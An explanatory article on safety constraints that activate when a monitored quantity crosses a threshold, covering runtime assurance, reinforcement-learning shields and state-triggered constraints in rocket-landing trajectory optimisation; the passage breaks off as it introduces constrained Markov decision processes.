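# Safety constraints that switch on when a monitored quantity crosses a threshold

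## What a threshold-activated safety constraint is

A threshold-activated safety constraint is a rule that restricts a machine's actions only while a monitored quantity is beyond a chosen value. Such rules shut down reactors, brake cars and pull aircraft out of dives. Since about 2017, researchers have also applied them to software that learns by trial and error.

For example, suppose a vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s². The constraint requires the vehicle to brake at 5 m/s² or harder if the gap to the obstacle is below 15 m.

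A vehicle at speed $v$ that brakes at a constant rate $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop, which here is $10^2/(2 \times 5) = 10$ m, covered in 2 seconds. If braking starts exactly 15 m from the obstacle, the vehicle stops 5 m short of it. At 10 m/s, the vehicle would cover that 5 m margin in half a second. The braking rate is realistic. UN Regulation 152 covers automatic emergency braking in cars and vans, and a proposed amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026), describes emergency braking as a demand of at least 5.0 m/s².

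### The four parts of a rule

The *trigger condition* determines whether the rule applies now. For the vehicle, it is "gap below 15 m", where 15 m is the *threshold*. The *constraint* is the limit that must hold while the trigger condition is true. In this example, the vehicle must brake at 5 m/s² or more. The *response* is whatever the system does on activation to meet that limit, and the *release condition* is the test for ending the response and returning to normal control.

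The constraint in this example is distinct from the response, because several responses could satisfy it. The vehicle could remove every weaker braking level from the options available to its driving software. It could let the software choose freely and then raise the braking demand to 5 m/s². Or it could pass control to a simpler program that only brakes. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses the last kind of fallback in its train examples, where braking is always an allowed action and a possible fallback policy is to brake with maximal force.

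The rule as worded has no separate release condition. Once the vehicle has stopped 5 m from the obstacle, the gap is still below 15 m, so the rule still requires braking. If the obstacle is a wall, the vehicle stays there permanently. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) distinguish two designs. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the danger test becomes false, which for this vehicle means when the obstacle moves away. A latched system holds the response until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing, the machine reaching a particular configuration, or a human operator examining the problem and handing control back.

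### States, actions, policies and the safe set

Research on learning agents usually describes a machine and its surroundings as a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write it as a tuple $(S, s_I, A, P, R)$. $S$ is a set of states and $s_I$ is the starting state. A state includes whatever affects what happens next, which for the vehicle is the gap $d$ and the speed $v$. $A$ is the set of actions the controller can take, here the possible braking demands. The function $P$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. It uses probabilities because the same action can have different results, as when the same pressure on the pedal slows a car less on a wet patch. $R$ assigns a reward to each step.

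A *policy* is a mapping from states to actions: in this situation, do that. Reinforcement learning is the search, by trial and error, for a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ of the rewards $r_t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The safety rule stands outside this sum. It removes policies from consideration, however much reward they would earn, unless they satisfy

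$$d_t < 15 \;\Rightarrow\; a_t \ge 5$$

at every step $t$, with $a_t$ the braking demand.

The *safe set* contains the states in which no harm is occurring. For the vehicle, these are all the states with a gap above zero. A state can be in the safe set even if harm is unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot avoid the crash. The set that matters for setting a threshold is the *recoverable set*, which contains the states from which the response still works if it starts now. Hobbs and colleagues call the safe set the "constraint set" and the recoverable set the "safe set".

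### How it differs from a limit that always applies

If the designer replaced the 15 m rule with a speed cap of 5 m/s everywhere, the cap would need no obstacle sensor. Each kilometre would take 200 seconds instead of 100, even with nothing in the way. The stopping distance would fall to 2.5 m, but the cap would not make anybody brake for an obstacle.

The conditional rule costs nothing on an empty road. Logically it amounts to the statement "the gap is at least 15 m, or the braking is at least 5 m/s²", and a vehicle with a clear road ahead satisfies the first half without doing anything. (A long record of compliance may therefore contain no test of the brakes at all.)

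Most conditional rules serve a requirement that always applies. The vehicle must never hit the obstacle, and the rule has a threshold because braking takes distance. Alshiekh and colleagues give a similar example with a 100-litre hot-water tank. Their specification requires that the tank never overflow or run dry and that the inflow valve, once switched, keep its setting for at least three seconds. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, while the outflow may be zero. Opening the valve can therefore add up to 6 litres before it can be closed again, which would bring a tank at 93 litres to 99. From these facts their algorithm derived a rule that was not in the specification, forbidding the valve from being opened when the level is above 93 litres.

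### What designers gain and what they give up

Safety constraints are usually enforced conditionally so that they don't interfere with normal operation. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over an F-16 fighter when it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Its developers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere", "prevent collisions". Hobbs and colleagues report that this ordering was critical to the system's acceptance, even though it put the system's purpose last. A system that interfered with the pilot during landings or low-level flight would have been switched off.

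Another reason is that these mechanisms can reduce the work of verification. A complex controller, such as a neural network, may be impossible to verify to the standard required in aviation. If a small monitor and a simple backup can guarantee safety whatever the complex controller does, engineers can concentrate the proof on those two parts and need not repeat it each time the rest of the system is updated. Hobbs and colleagues add that such a mechanism should raise confidence in a system without replacing all confidence in the main controller.

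Some limits also make sense only in part of the operating range. A rocket coming in to land at high speed must keep its angle of attack, the angle between its axis and its direction of travel through the air, small, because at large angles the aerodynamic loads grow large and engineers model them poorly. At low speed a large angle is harmless, and some landing manoeuvres require it. *Successive Convexification for Real-Time 6-DoF Powered Descent Guidance with State-Triggered Constraints* (Szmuk, Reynolds and Açıkmeşe, 2018) therefore limits the angle of attack only above a chosen speed. Applying the limit at all speeds would rule out useful trajectories without improving safety.

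The drawback is that safety then depends on a measurement and a switch. The speed cap still works when the obstacle sensor stops working, but the 15 m rule fails if the sensor misreads the gap, the program that compares the reading with 15 hangs, or the command never reaches the brakes.

A faulty measurement can make the safety response itself dangerous. Auto GCAS recovers an aircraft by rolling the wings level and pulling up, so a navigation unit that misreports which way is up could make it roll the aircraft inverted and pull into the ground. Its requirements therefore forbid automatic recovery while a supporting subsystem has a fault, which leaves the pilot without the protection during that time. This tradeoff is sensible with a trained pilot in the cockpit, but it would be much worse for a vehicle with nobody aboard.

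### Where the idea came from

A trip is a device that puts a process into a safe state when a variable crosses a preset value. Industrial plants had automatic trips long before anyone described the idea in control theory. One of the better-documented early examples comes from Chicago, where Enrico Fermi's team was bringing the first nuclear reactor towards a self-sustaining reaction on 2 December 1942. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy* describes a weighted safety rod that would drop in automatically if the neutron intensity became too high. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), the rod dropped late that morning because the team had set the trip point too low, although nothing was wrong with the reactor. They reset the rod, and the reaction became self-sustaining that afternoon. As backups, one man stood ready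 with an axe to cut the rope that held up an emergency rod, and three more waited above the pile to flood it with a cadmium solution.

US nuclear regulation later made the logic explicit. The licensing rule in eCFR's *Technical specifications*, which dates from 1968, separates a safety limit from the setting of the automatic device that protects it. The limit protects the physical barriers that guard against a release of radioactivity. The setting must make the device act early enough to correct the situation before the monitored variable exceeds the limit. In the running example, the limit is a gap of zero and the setting is 15 m. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must also shut it down and may not resume operation until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorises it.

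The *Simplex architecture* of the 1990s applied this pattern to software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) starts from a practical problem in factories, which were keeping outdated control programs because any change might stop production. Running several copies of a program and taking a majority vote did not help. If engineers upgraded a minority of the copies, the old copies outvoted the new ones, and if they upgraded a majority and the new version had a bug, the system failed.

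Sha and colleagues instead let two different controllers coexist and judged them by their effect on the plant. They divided the plant's states into operational states, mishap states (damage or injury) and hazardous states in between. A safety device activates when the plant leaves the operational states, which they compare to a circuit breaker tripping when the current is too high. If the plant does not fail safely by itself, a trusted safety unit sits between the application software and everything else so that it can lock the application in a safe state.

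Reduced to its core, the design has an untrusted primary controller that proposes a command $u_{des}$, a backup controller that computes a safe command $u_b$, a monitor that watches the plant, and a switch that sends one of the two commands on:

$$u = \begin{cases} u_b & \text{if the trigger condition is true} \\ u_{des} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the vehicle, the driving software supplies $u_{des}$, the constant demand for 5 m/s² is $u_b$, and the monitor compares the gap with 15 m. The switch works regardless of how the driving software computes $u_{des}$. Crenshaw (2008), summarising a later paper by Sha, describes the result as a system that keeps the safety of one algorithm and gains the features of the other.

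Sha and colleagues demonstrated the idea on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it, and invited the audience to insert bugs into the control software while it ran. They reported that control could improve but not degrade. The demonstration was persuasive, but the pendulum is a small and well-understood system. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the idea to a process from semiconductor manufacturing. The wider family of such designs is now called *runtime assurance*, and the primary controller may be a person. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS took over and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

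Alshiekh and colleagues applied the pattern to reinforcement learning in 2017 using a *shield*, an idea that Bloem and others had earlier proposed for systems in general. Their shield either gives the learning agent a list of safe actions or corrects an unsafe choice afterwards. It must act early, just as a car heading for a cliff must slow down long before the edge. The algorithm treats the problem as a game against the environment and blocks an action only if the environment could then force a violation. The guarantee holds only as long as the real environment does nothing that the algorithm's simplified model of it excludes.

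*Follow the STARs* (2025) also treats minimal interference as the ideal, with a shield that intervenes if and only if a violation would otherwise follow. By that standard, the 15 m rule intervenes too early, because a shield with perfect brakes and a perfect sensor could wait until the gap was 10 m.

In 2018, Szmuk and colleagues introduced *state-triggered constraints* for rocket landings. A computer plans the whole trajectory in advance, and the planning problem includes the condition that activates each constraint. Earlier planners mostly enforced constraints over time intervals fixed beforehand, which is awkward when the plan itself determines when the rocket will be moving fast.

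### Three ways to fail

All of these designs can go wrong in the same three ways, and the vehicle is enough to define them.

- *Late activation*: the response begins after the system has left the recoverable set. The brakes bite at 8 m, where stopping takes 10, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s.
- *Missed activation*: the response never begins although the true state called for it. The sensor does not register the obstacle, and the vehicle hits it at the full 10 m/s.
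- *False activation*: the response begins although the true state did not call for it. The sensor takes a steel plate in the road for an obstacle 12 m ahead, and the vehicle brakes hard with nothing in front of it.

A false alarm can cause harm even when it only makes the vehicle stop. A following driver may not expect the stop, and the vehicle's own driver may lose patience and switch the system off, so that it no longer responds to real obstacles. The text of UN Regulation 152, which MarkLines reproduces, refers to false braking that encourages drivers to do this.

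## Writing the rule as a constraint an optimiser can solve

A monitor can apply the 15 m rule with an if-statement, because at each moment it has one measured gap to compare with the threshold. A program that plans a whole journey in advance has no gaps to compare until it has chosen a plan, and the best plan depends on where the rule applies. Planning programs usually pass this problem to an optimiser, software that searches for the values of many variables that minimise a quantity such as time or fuel while satisfying a list of equations and inequalities. Fast optimisers follow slopes, so they need the list to consist of continuous functions. An if-statement has no slope to follow, so the programmer has to rewrite the rule using functions that do.

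### The rule as an implication

Reynolds, Szmuk and colleagues (2019), in *Dual Quaternion Based Powered Descent Guidance with State-Triggered Constraints*, write the general rule as

$$g(z) < 0 \;\Rightarrow\; c(z) \le 0.$$

Here $z$ stands for everything the optimiser chooses, including the planned position, speed and acceleration at each time. The trigger function $g$ is negative when the rule applies, and the constraint function $c$ is zero or negative when the limit holds. For the vehicle, $g = d - 15$ and $c = a + 5$. Because $a$ now means acceleration, it is negative during braking, and "brake at 5 m/s² or harder" becomes $a \le -5$. Despite the name "state-triggered", $g$ can also depend on a control setting or on the time.

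Every implication is equivalent to its contrapositive, which here is $c(z) > 0 \Rightarrow g(z) \ge 0$: a vehicle that is not braking at 5 m/s² must be at least 15 m from the obstacle. This is no use to a monitor, which cannot change the gap it has just measured. A planner chooses the gap as well as the braking, so it can comply by keeping its distance. (A plan that never comes within 15 m satisfies the rule vacuously, which causes trouble when a learning agent does it.)

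The implication also holds in one direction only. The rule doesn't restrict braking when the gap is 20 m, so the vehicle may still brake at 5 m/s² for a red light. If the rule were "brake at 5 m/s² or harder if and only if the gap is below 15 m", that stop would be a violation.

Szmuk and colleagues use this difference to distinguish their method from *complementarity constraints*, an older tool that they describe as two-way. A complementarity constraint requires at least one of two nonnegative quantities to be zero. The height of a ball above the floor and the force of the floor on the ball are such a pair. The follow-up by Szmuk, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), *Successive Convexification for 6-DoF Powered Descent Guidance with Compound State-Triggered Constraints*, shows how to build a complementarity constraint from one-way rules. The equality form of the one-way rule is $g < 0 \Rightarrow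 c = 0$. Adding a second rule, $g > 0 \Rightarrow c = 0$, gives $g \cdot c = 0$, which is a complementarity constraint if neither function may be negative.

### Encoding the rule with a binary variable

The most common encoding adds a variable $\delta$ that can only be 0 or 1, and a large constant $M$:

$$g(z) \ge -M\delta, \qquad c(z) \le M(1-\delta), \qquad \delta \in \{0,1\}.$$

If $g$ is negative, the first inequality holds only if $\delta = 1$, and the second then becomes $c \le 0$. If $g$ is zero or positive, $\delta$ can be 0, and the second inequality then only requires $c \le M$, which does not restrict $c$ if $M$ is large enough.

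For the vehicle, $M = 15$ is enough. At a gap of 12 m, the first inequality becomes $-3 \ge -15\delta$, which forces $\delta = 1$ and hence $a \le -5$. At 20 m, $\delta$ can be 0 and the limit is $a \le 10$, which has no effect because a car can't accelerate that fast.

A much larger $M$ is unsafe, because solvers accept values of $\delta$ that are only nearly whole. Suppose $M$ is 1,000,000 and the solver treats 0.00001 as zero. The first inequality then allows $g$ to fall to $-10$ when $\delta$ is 0.00001, which still counts as 0, so the vehicle can be 5 m from the obstacle without the constraint requiring it to brake.

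The larger problem is computation time, because the plan needs one binary variable for each time point at which the rule might apply. Twenty time points give $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations of on and off, and thirty give about a billion. Branch-and-bound algorithms discard most combinations without examining them, but Reynolds and colleagues point out that their worst-case running time still grows exponentially. A rocket landing would take even longer to plan because its equations are nonlinear, so each combination would need several rounds of calculation. Reynolds and colleagues put the time available in space applications at about a second or less, and conclude that mixed-integer methods are a poor fit. These methods could still be a reasonable choice for planning overnight on a large computer.

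### Deriving the continuous form

Szmuk and colleagues replaced the binary variable with a continuous one. They derived the method for an equality, $c = 0$, and noted that it carries over to inequalities. In inequality form, the first step is to introduce an auxiliary variable $\sigma$ and require

$$g(z) + \sigma \ge 0, \qquad \sigma \ge 0, \qquad \sigma \cdot c(z) \le 0.$$

If $g$ is negative, $\sigma$ must be at least $-g$, which is positive. The third condition, $\sigma c \le 0$, then requires $c \le 0$, so the limit holds. If $g$ is zero or positive, $\sigma$ can be 0, and the third condition is then true for any $c$.

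This already reproduces the implication, but it leaves $\sigma$ undetermined. At 12 m, $\sigma$ could be 3 or 100. At 20 m it could be 0, or it could be 7, in which case the vehicle would have to brake for no reason. The second step removes the ambiguity with a complementarity condition:

$$\sigma \ge 0, \qquad g(z) + \sigma \ge 0, \qquad \sigma \cdot (g(z) + \sigma) = 0.$$

The product is zero only if $\sigma = 0$ or $\sigma = -g$. The first is allowed only when $g \ge 0$, and the second only when $g \le 0$. For every $g$ there is exactly one solution:

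$$\sigma = -\min(g(z), 0).$$

At 12 m this gives 3, the depth of the intrusion past the threshold, and at 20 m it gives 0. Substituting it into the condition on $c$ leaves a single constraint with no extra variable:

$$h(z) = -\min(g(z), 0) \cdot c(z) \le 0.$$

For the vehicle at 20 m, $h = 0 \times (a + 5) = 0$, so any acceleration satisfies the constraint. At 12 m, $h = 3(a + 5)$, which is zero or negative only if $a$ is $-5$ m/s² or lower. Braking at 4 m/s² gives $h = 3(-4 + 5) = 3$, which violates the constraint.

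The product enforces the rule only loosely close to the threshold, because numerical solvers accept a value of $h$ slightly above zero, up to a small tolerance. At 14.99 m the multiplier is only 0.01, so with a tolerance of 0.001 the solver accepts any $a$ for which $0.01(a+5) \le 0.001$. Braking at 4.9 m/s² therefore passes, although it breaches the rule by 0.1 m/s². In general, the permitted breach is the tolerance divided by the depth of the intrusion.

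| Gap | Multiplier $\sigma$ | Weakest braking allowed by the rule | Weakest braking accepted at tolerance 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0 | none | none |
| 14.99 m | 0.01 | 5 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² |
| 14.9 m | 0.1 | 5 m/s² | 4.99 m/s² |
| 12 m | 3 | 5 m/s² | 4.9997 m/s² |

At 14.9998 m the permitted breach is the full 5 m/s², so coasting satisfies the constraint. This doesn't matter for a vehicle that crosses the last centimetre in a thousandth of a second, but it can matter in a plan that stays at the threshold for a while. Optimised plans often do, because the optimal plan tends to lie at a limit. A simple remedy is to move the trigger out to 15.1 m. The multiplier at 15 m is then 0.1, so the breach there cannot exceed 0.01 m/s².

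### Rules with several conditions

Real rules often combine conditions. The vehicle's designer might want it to brake only if the gap is below 15 m *and* the speed is above 2 m/s, so it can still creep into a parking space. In their 2019 paper, Szmuk and colleagues handled such *compound* triggers with sums and products. Let $s_i = -\min(g_i, 0)$ measure how far trigger $i$ is past its threshold, and let $r_j = \max(c_j, 0)$ measure how far limit $j$ is exceeded. Neither can be negative. Each rule in the table then holds exactly when the expression beside it is zero.

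| Rule | Expression, for two triggers and two limits |
|---|---|
| If both triggers are true, both limits hold | $s_1 s_2 \, (r_1 + r_2)$ |
| If both triggers are true, at least one limit holds | $s_1 s_2 \, r_1 r_2$ |
| If either trigger is true, both limits hold | $(s_1 + s_2)(r_1 + r_2)$ |
| If either trigger is true, at least one limit holds | $(s_1 + s_2)\, r_1 r_2$ |

Multiplying non-negative terms expresses "and", because the product is positive only if every term is. Adding them expresses "or", because the sum is positive if any term is. At 12 m and 10 m/s, the vehicle's combined multiplier is $3 \times 8 = 24$, and at 12 m and 1 m/s it is $3 \times 0 = 0$. Multiplying also worsens the weakness near the threshold. At 14.9 m and 2.1 m/s the multiplier is $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, the same as the single rule gives one centimetre inside its threshold.

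In the paper's examples, a rocket landing in a canyon must stay above the rim if it is too far left *or* too far right, and a rocket landing beside a mesa must stay above the top if it is horizontally inside all of the mesa's edges. Reynolds and colleagues use an "and" trigger for a camera that must point at the landing site while the rocket is between a minimum and a maximum distance from it. Outside that band, the camera can point elsewhere, although a separate limit on the rocket's tilt still applies.

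### Landing a rocket under the rule

The first application of the method was the angle-of-attack limit at high speed. The trigger function is $g = V_\alpha - \lVert v \rVert$, where $\lVert v \rVert$ is the rocket's speed and $V_\alpha$ the speed above which the limit applies. The constraint function is

$$c = \cos(\alpha_{max})\,\lVert v \rVert + e_1 \cdot v,$$

where $e_1$ is the direction of the rocket's nose and $v$ its velocity, both in the same coordinates. A rocket that descends tail first moves almost opposite to its nose, so $e_1 \cdot v$ is close to $-\lVert v \rVert$ and $c$ is negative. As the rocket tilts away from its direction of travel, $c$ rises, and it reaches zero at the angle $\alpha_{max}$.

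In the simulation by Szmuk and colleagues, the angle was limited to 3° at speeds above 2.0, in units scaled to the problem. Without the rule, the planned trajectory exceeded 3° while the rocket was still fast. With it, the angle stayed below 3° until the speed had dropped to 2.0, about two time units into the burn. The rocket then flew at exactly 2.0 for the next time unit. The angle was by then above 3°, so the contrapositive capped the speed, although going faster might have improved the trajectory.

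The 2019 simulation limited the angle of attack to 10° whenever the speed was above 2.5. The rocket first slowed down on its original path, then turned so sharply that its angle of attack came close to 90°. Later it brought the angle back below 10° and accelerated past 2.5 again because that shortened the burn, although nobody had specified a second fast phase.

Szmuk and colleagues considered three simpler methods and rejected each for this problem.

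- *Solve twice.* Plan without the rule, note the times at which the trigger condition is true, and plan again with the limit imposed at those times. The new limit changes the trajectory, which changes the times. If the first plan has the vehicle inside 15 m from second 4 to second 6, a second plan that brakes during those seconds may enter the zone at a different moment, with the limit on when it is not needed and off when it is. Repeating the process may never settle, because the optimiser has no information about how the plan affects the trigger.
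- *Use a smooth limit.* Replace the switch with a curve that gives the maximum angle at every speed. The 2019 paper concedes that this suits some cases, such as a limit that should differ between intermediate and high speeds. But a suitable curve is hard to find, especially with several variables, and a steep or complicated one can make the problem hard to solve reliably.
- *Split the flight into phases.* Make the first phase fast with a limited angle, and the second slow with a free angle. This satisfies the rule by construction and works well for a rocket that drops its stages in a known order. It fixes the number and order of phases in advance, so it could not have produced the second fast phase.

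The planner uses *successive convexification*. It starts with a rough guess at the trajectory and replaces each nonconvex function with a straight-line approximation around that guess. The simplified problem is convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best overall, and solvers handle such problems quickly. The solution becomes the next guess, and the process repeats until the trajectory stops changing.

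When Szmuk and colleagues added the angle-of-attack rule to the version with lift and drag, the median solver time on a 2014 laptop rose from 0.276 to 0.504 seconds, and the number of rounds rose from four to seven. The slowest run of any version took 0.682 seconds. These are good results for a landing computer, but the evidence is narrow because each version was timed ten times from the same starting position and velocity, on a laptop rather than a flight processor.

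The burn was shorter and used less fuel with the rule than without it, even though an extra constraint can never improve the best possible solution. Szmuk and colleagues suggest that the rule happened to push the search towards a better local solution. The planner therefore finds a good trajectory, but not necessarily the best one.

### How the iterations can miss an activation

The straight-line approximation explains both why the method works and one way in which it goes wrong. Suppose one round ends with the vehicle at 12 m and braking at only 4 m/s². There, $h = (15 - d)(a + 5) = 3$. It falls by 1 for each extra metre of gap and rises by 3 for each extra m/s² of acceleration, so the next round works with

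$$3 - (d - 12) + 3(a + 4) \le 0.$$

The optimiser can satisfy this constraint by braking at 5 m/s² or by moving the vehicle back to 15 m. The solve-twice method lacks the information that either option works. The optimiser can also mix the two, with a gap of 13.5 m and braking at 4.5 m/s². This mix breaks the real rule, so another round has to correct it.

Now suppose the round ended with the vehicle coasting at 15.5 m. The rule did not apply there, so $h$ and its slope were both zero. Szmuk and colleagues include the approximation only at time points where the previous round triggered the rule, and use zero everywhere else. The next round can therefore place the vehicle at 12 m without braking. If another round follows, it will apply the rule, because the trigger condition will then be true.

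A penalty on moving far from the previous trajectory makes such jumps smaller, and once the rounds have converged, the trajectory barely changes between them, so little can be missed. But a planner that runs out of time may use a trajectory from before convergence, and Szmuk and colleagues say that these may break the constraints. They offer no proof that the process converges, although they found that it worked well in practice. Testing the finished plan against the original if-statement takes very little computation and catches such violations at every time point in the plan.

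The flat region causes a different problem for general-purpose solvers. *CALIPSO* (Howell, Tracy and colleagues, 2022), named after the trajectory solver it presents, reports that the usual form of the constraint "linearizes poorly". For the vehicle, if a solver round ends at 12 m with braking at 6 m/s², the straight-line approximation, extended to 20 m, requires braking at about 7.7 m/s², where the real rule requires none.

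They also report that the usual form can violate the *linear independence constraint qualification* (LICQ), an assumption behind the convergence theory of standard solvers. A constraint's gradient is the list of its slopes in every variable. LICQ requires that, among the constraints exactly at their limits, no gradient can be built by scaling and adding the others. At 20 m, $h$ is at its limit of zero and all its slopes are zero. Multiplying the other gradients by zero produces the same list of zeros, so LICQ fails wherever the rule is off.

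Howell and colleagues therefore used an equivalent form based on complementarity, but it has the same defect. For a ball at height $z$ above the floor with contact force $\gamma$, the conditions are $z\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma \ge 0$. While the ball is in the air, $\gamma = 0$ and the gradients of both conditions point along $\gamma$, so one is a multiple of the other. This violates the linear independence constraint qualification (LICQ), and a standard solver has no well-defined next step. CALIPSO avoids the problem by solving a relaxed version of the equations and tightening it as the search proceeds, which does not require LICQ.

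CALIPSO's developers tested it on a spacecraft landing between two raised keep-out zones. CALIPSO found a path that stayed out of them, whereas Ipopt, a widely used general-purpose solver, returned one that was inside a keep-out zone for much of the way. This is a single problem, run by CALIPSO's own developers, with no comparison to successive convexification. They also warn that good starting guesses remain crucial for their contact problems. Ipopt's failure still matters because a designer who enters $h(z) \le 0$ into a standard solver is doing roughly what they describe.

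### Between the time points

A computer cannot check a trajectory at every instant, so planners enforce constraints at a limited number of time points, called *nodes*, and do not check the trajectory between them. Szmuk and colleagues used 20 nodes in 2018 and 30 in 2019.

Suppose the vehicle's planner uses nodes half a second apart and holds each acceleration until the next node. At one node the vehicle is coasting at 10 m/s with a gap of 15.5 m, so the rule does not apply. At the next, the gap is 10.5 m and the vehicle starts braking at 5 m/s². The plan complies at every node, yet the vehicle has covered 4.5 m of the braking zone without touching the brakes, and it stops half a metre from the obstacle instead of 5 m. (Sampling delays a running monitor in a similar way.)

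The same thing happened in the 2019 simulation by Szmuk and colleagues. The rocket had to avoid a cube-shaped region near the landing site. It was outside the cube at all 30 nodes, but its path clipped the cube between nodes 14 and 15. They called this a common artefact and left it for others to deal with. Adding nodes makes the gaps between them smaller but doesn't eliminate them, and it makes the problem slower to solve.

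Elango, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-Time Constraint Satisfaction*, add a variable $y$ that accumulates constraint violations along the trajectory. It stays constant while every constraint holds and rises at a rate equal to the square of the excess while one is broken. Because $y$ never falls, if it has the same value at both ends of an interval, then no constraint was broken in between, except possibly at isolated instants. The idea of integrating violations dates from the 1960s; Elango and colleagues combined it with a fast solver and worked out what it guarantees.

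Uzun, Açıkmeşe and Carson (2025), in *Sequential Convex Programming for 6-DoF Powered Descent Guidance*, extended the method to triggered constraints. For a single rule, the meter runs at the rate

$$\dot{y} = \max(0, -g)^2 \cdot \max(0, c)^2,$$

which is positive only when the trigger condition is true and the limit is broken. In the vehicle's faulty plan, the rule is broken for 0.45 seconds, with $c = 5$ and an intrusion that grows at 10 m/s. Over that half-second interval $y$ rises by about 76, when it should not rise at all, and the optimiser rejects the plan.

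Requiring a rise of exactly zero brings back the trouble with LICQ, because the slopes of the meter vanish wherever the constraints hold. Elango and colleagues therefore allow a small rise $\epsilon$ in each interval and calculate how large a momentary violation could hide inside it. For small enough $\epsilon$, the bound is

$$(4\epsilon\omega)^{1/3},$$

where $\omega$ is a constant that reflects how fast the constraint function can change. For a plain limit on the gap, with the gap changing at up to 10 m/s and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, it comes to 3.4 cm. The designer can tighten the limit by that amount, after which the original limit holds at every instant. Because of the cube root, reducing the bound to 3.4 mm takes an $\epsilon$ a thousand times smaller.

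For triggered constraints, squaring worsens the weakness near the threshold. Each second, a vehicle at 14.99 m that brakes at 4.9 m/s² adds only $10^{-6}$ to the meter. Uzun and colleagues adjust their trigger functions to allow for the slack.

The method was tested on a simulated 100-tonne rocket that started 500 m above the ground, descending at 50 m/s, with only 15 nodes for the whole landing. Below 200 m, the rocket had to keep the landing site within 5° of its sensor's line of sight. Below 100 m, five more limits applied at once, including a maximum speed of 20 m/s and a maximum tilt of 5°. A compound rule set the permitted range of thrust, which was three times higher if the speed exceeded 35 m/s or the tilt exceeded 60°. The rocket crossed the thresholds at about 5.7, 11.1 and 15 seconds, each time between nodes, and the new limits held immediately after each crossing.

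This result comes from one simulated landing, for which Uzun and colleagues give no solve time. The method does address a weakness in an earlier planner of the same family, which enforced its constraints only at the nodes. They report that NASA selected that planner as the candidate for its precision-landing project, SPLICE, and that it ran on Blue Origin's New Shepard rocket in an open-loop test, computing trajectories without steering the vehicle.

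*A Fast Convergent Algorithm for Solving Non-convex Partially-Decoupled Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2026) applies the meter to problems with several decision-makers, where each agent plans its own trajectory but shares constraints with the others. It uses the cube of the excess instead of the square. Its constraints are not specifically triggered ones, but the underlying defect is the same.

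### Rules with deadlines

All the rules so far compare a trigger and a limit at the same instant. Many practical rules instead allow time to recover, for example by requiring a quantity to return below its limit within 2 seconds of crossing it. Operators use such rules for quantities that can briefly exceed their limit without causing harm, such as the load on a power line.

*Signal temporal logic* is a notation for such rules. As Uzun and colleagues summarise it, formulas consist of simple comparisons joined by "not", "and" and "until", and the other operators follow from these. "Eventually", written $F_{[a,b]}$, means that something is true at some moment between $a$ and $b$ seconds from now. "Always", written $G_{[a,b]}$, means that it is true throughout that period. If the vehicle has a speed limit of 10 m/s and the plan covers $T$ seconds, the deadline rule is

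$$G_{[0,T]}\big(v > 10 \;\Rightarrow\; F_{[0,2]}\,(v \le 10)\big).$$

Writing the rule out this way exposes a loophole. If the planner has a node every half-second, each 2-second window contains five nodes, and the formula requires only that at least one of the five is at or below 10 m/s. A vehicle that repeats the speeds 10.4, 10.3, 10.2, 10.1 and 9.9 m/s complies for ever, although it is over the limit at four nodes out of five. If the designer meant that the vehicle should return and stay there, the formula has to include it:

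$$G_{[0,T]}\big(v > 10 \;\Rightarrow\; F_{[0,2]}\,G_{[0,3]}\,(v \le 10)\big),$$

which requires the vehicle to return within 2 seconds and then remain below the limit for 3. The plan must also extend far enough past $T$ to contain the last deadline, or a crossing in the final second has nothing to answer to.

To give such a formula to an optimiser, engineers convert it into a number, called a *robustness measure*, that is positive when the rule holds with a margin and negative when it fails. For the first deadline rule, the measure takes the largest value of $10 - v$ in each window, then the smallest of these values. For the repeating speeds above, the measure is 0.1.

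Maximum and minimum functions are difficult for an optimiser that follows slopes. The slope of each depends on a single node, so the search can stall even though a valid plan exists. Encoding the functions exactly requires binary variables again, while smoothing them makes the search easier. A smooth measure is *sound* if every plan it accepts obeys the rule, and *complete* if it accepts every plan that does. Uzun and colleagues note that the usual approximations lose one of these properties, and they use a smooth measure that has both. At the nodes, "eventually" is a long "or" and "always" is a long "and", so a deadline rule becomes a large version of the compound rules above.

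Their rocket had no deadlines, however. All of its rules were same-instant implications, and they list a continuous-time treatment of "eventually" and "until" as future work, so their method still enforces a deadline only at the nodes. If the nodes are half a second apart and the vehicle crosses 10 m/s just after one of them, the rule first applies at the next node and the 2 seconds run from there. The vehicle can therefore be over the limit for almost 2.5 seconds. A designer who needs a true 2-second limit should set the deadline to 1.5 seconds.

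## Stating the rule for a learning agent

A planner can treat the rule as one more inequality because it has a model of the vehicle. A learning agent usually has no such model, so its designer has to express the rule either as a number the agent receives after each action or as a restriction on the actions it can try.

### Charging a cost while the trigger condition is true

The standard way to supply a number is a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). It adds a cost $c_t$ at each step, separate from the reward $r_t$, and a budget $B$ for the total. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

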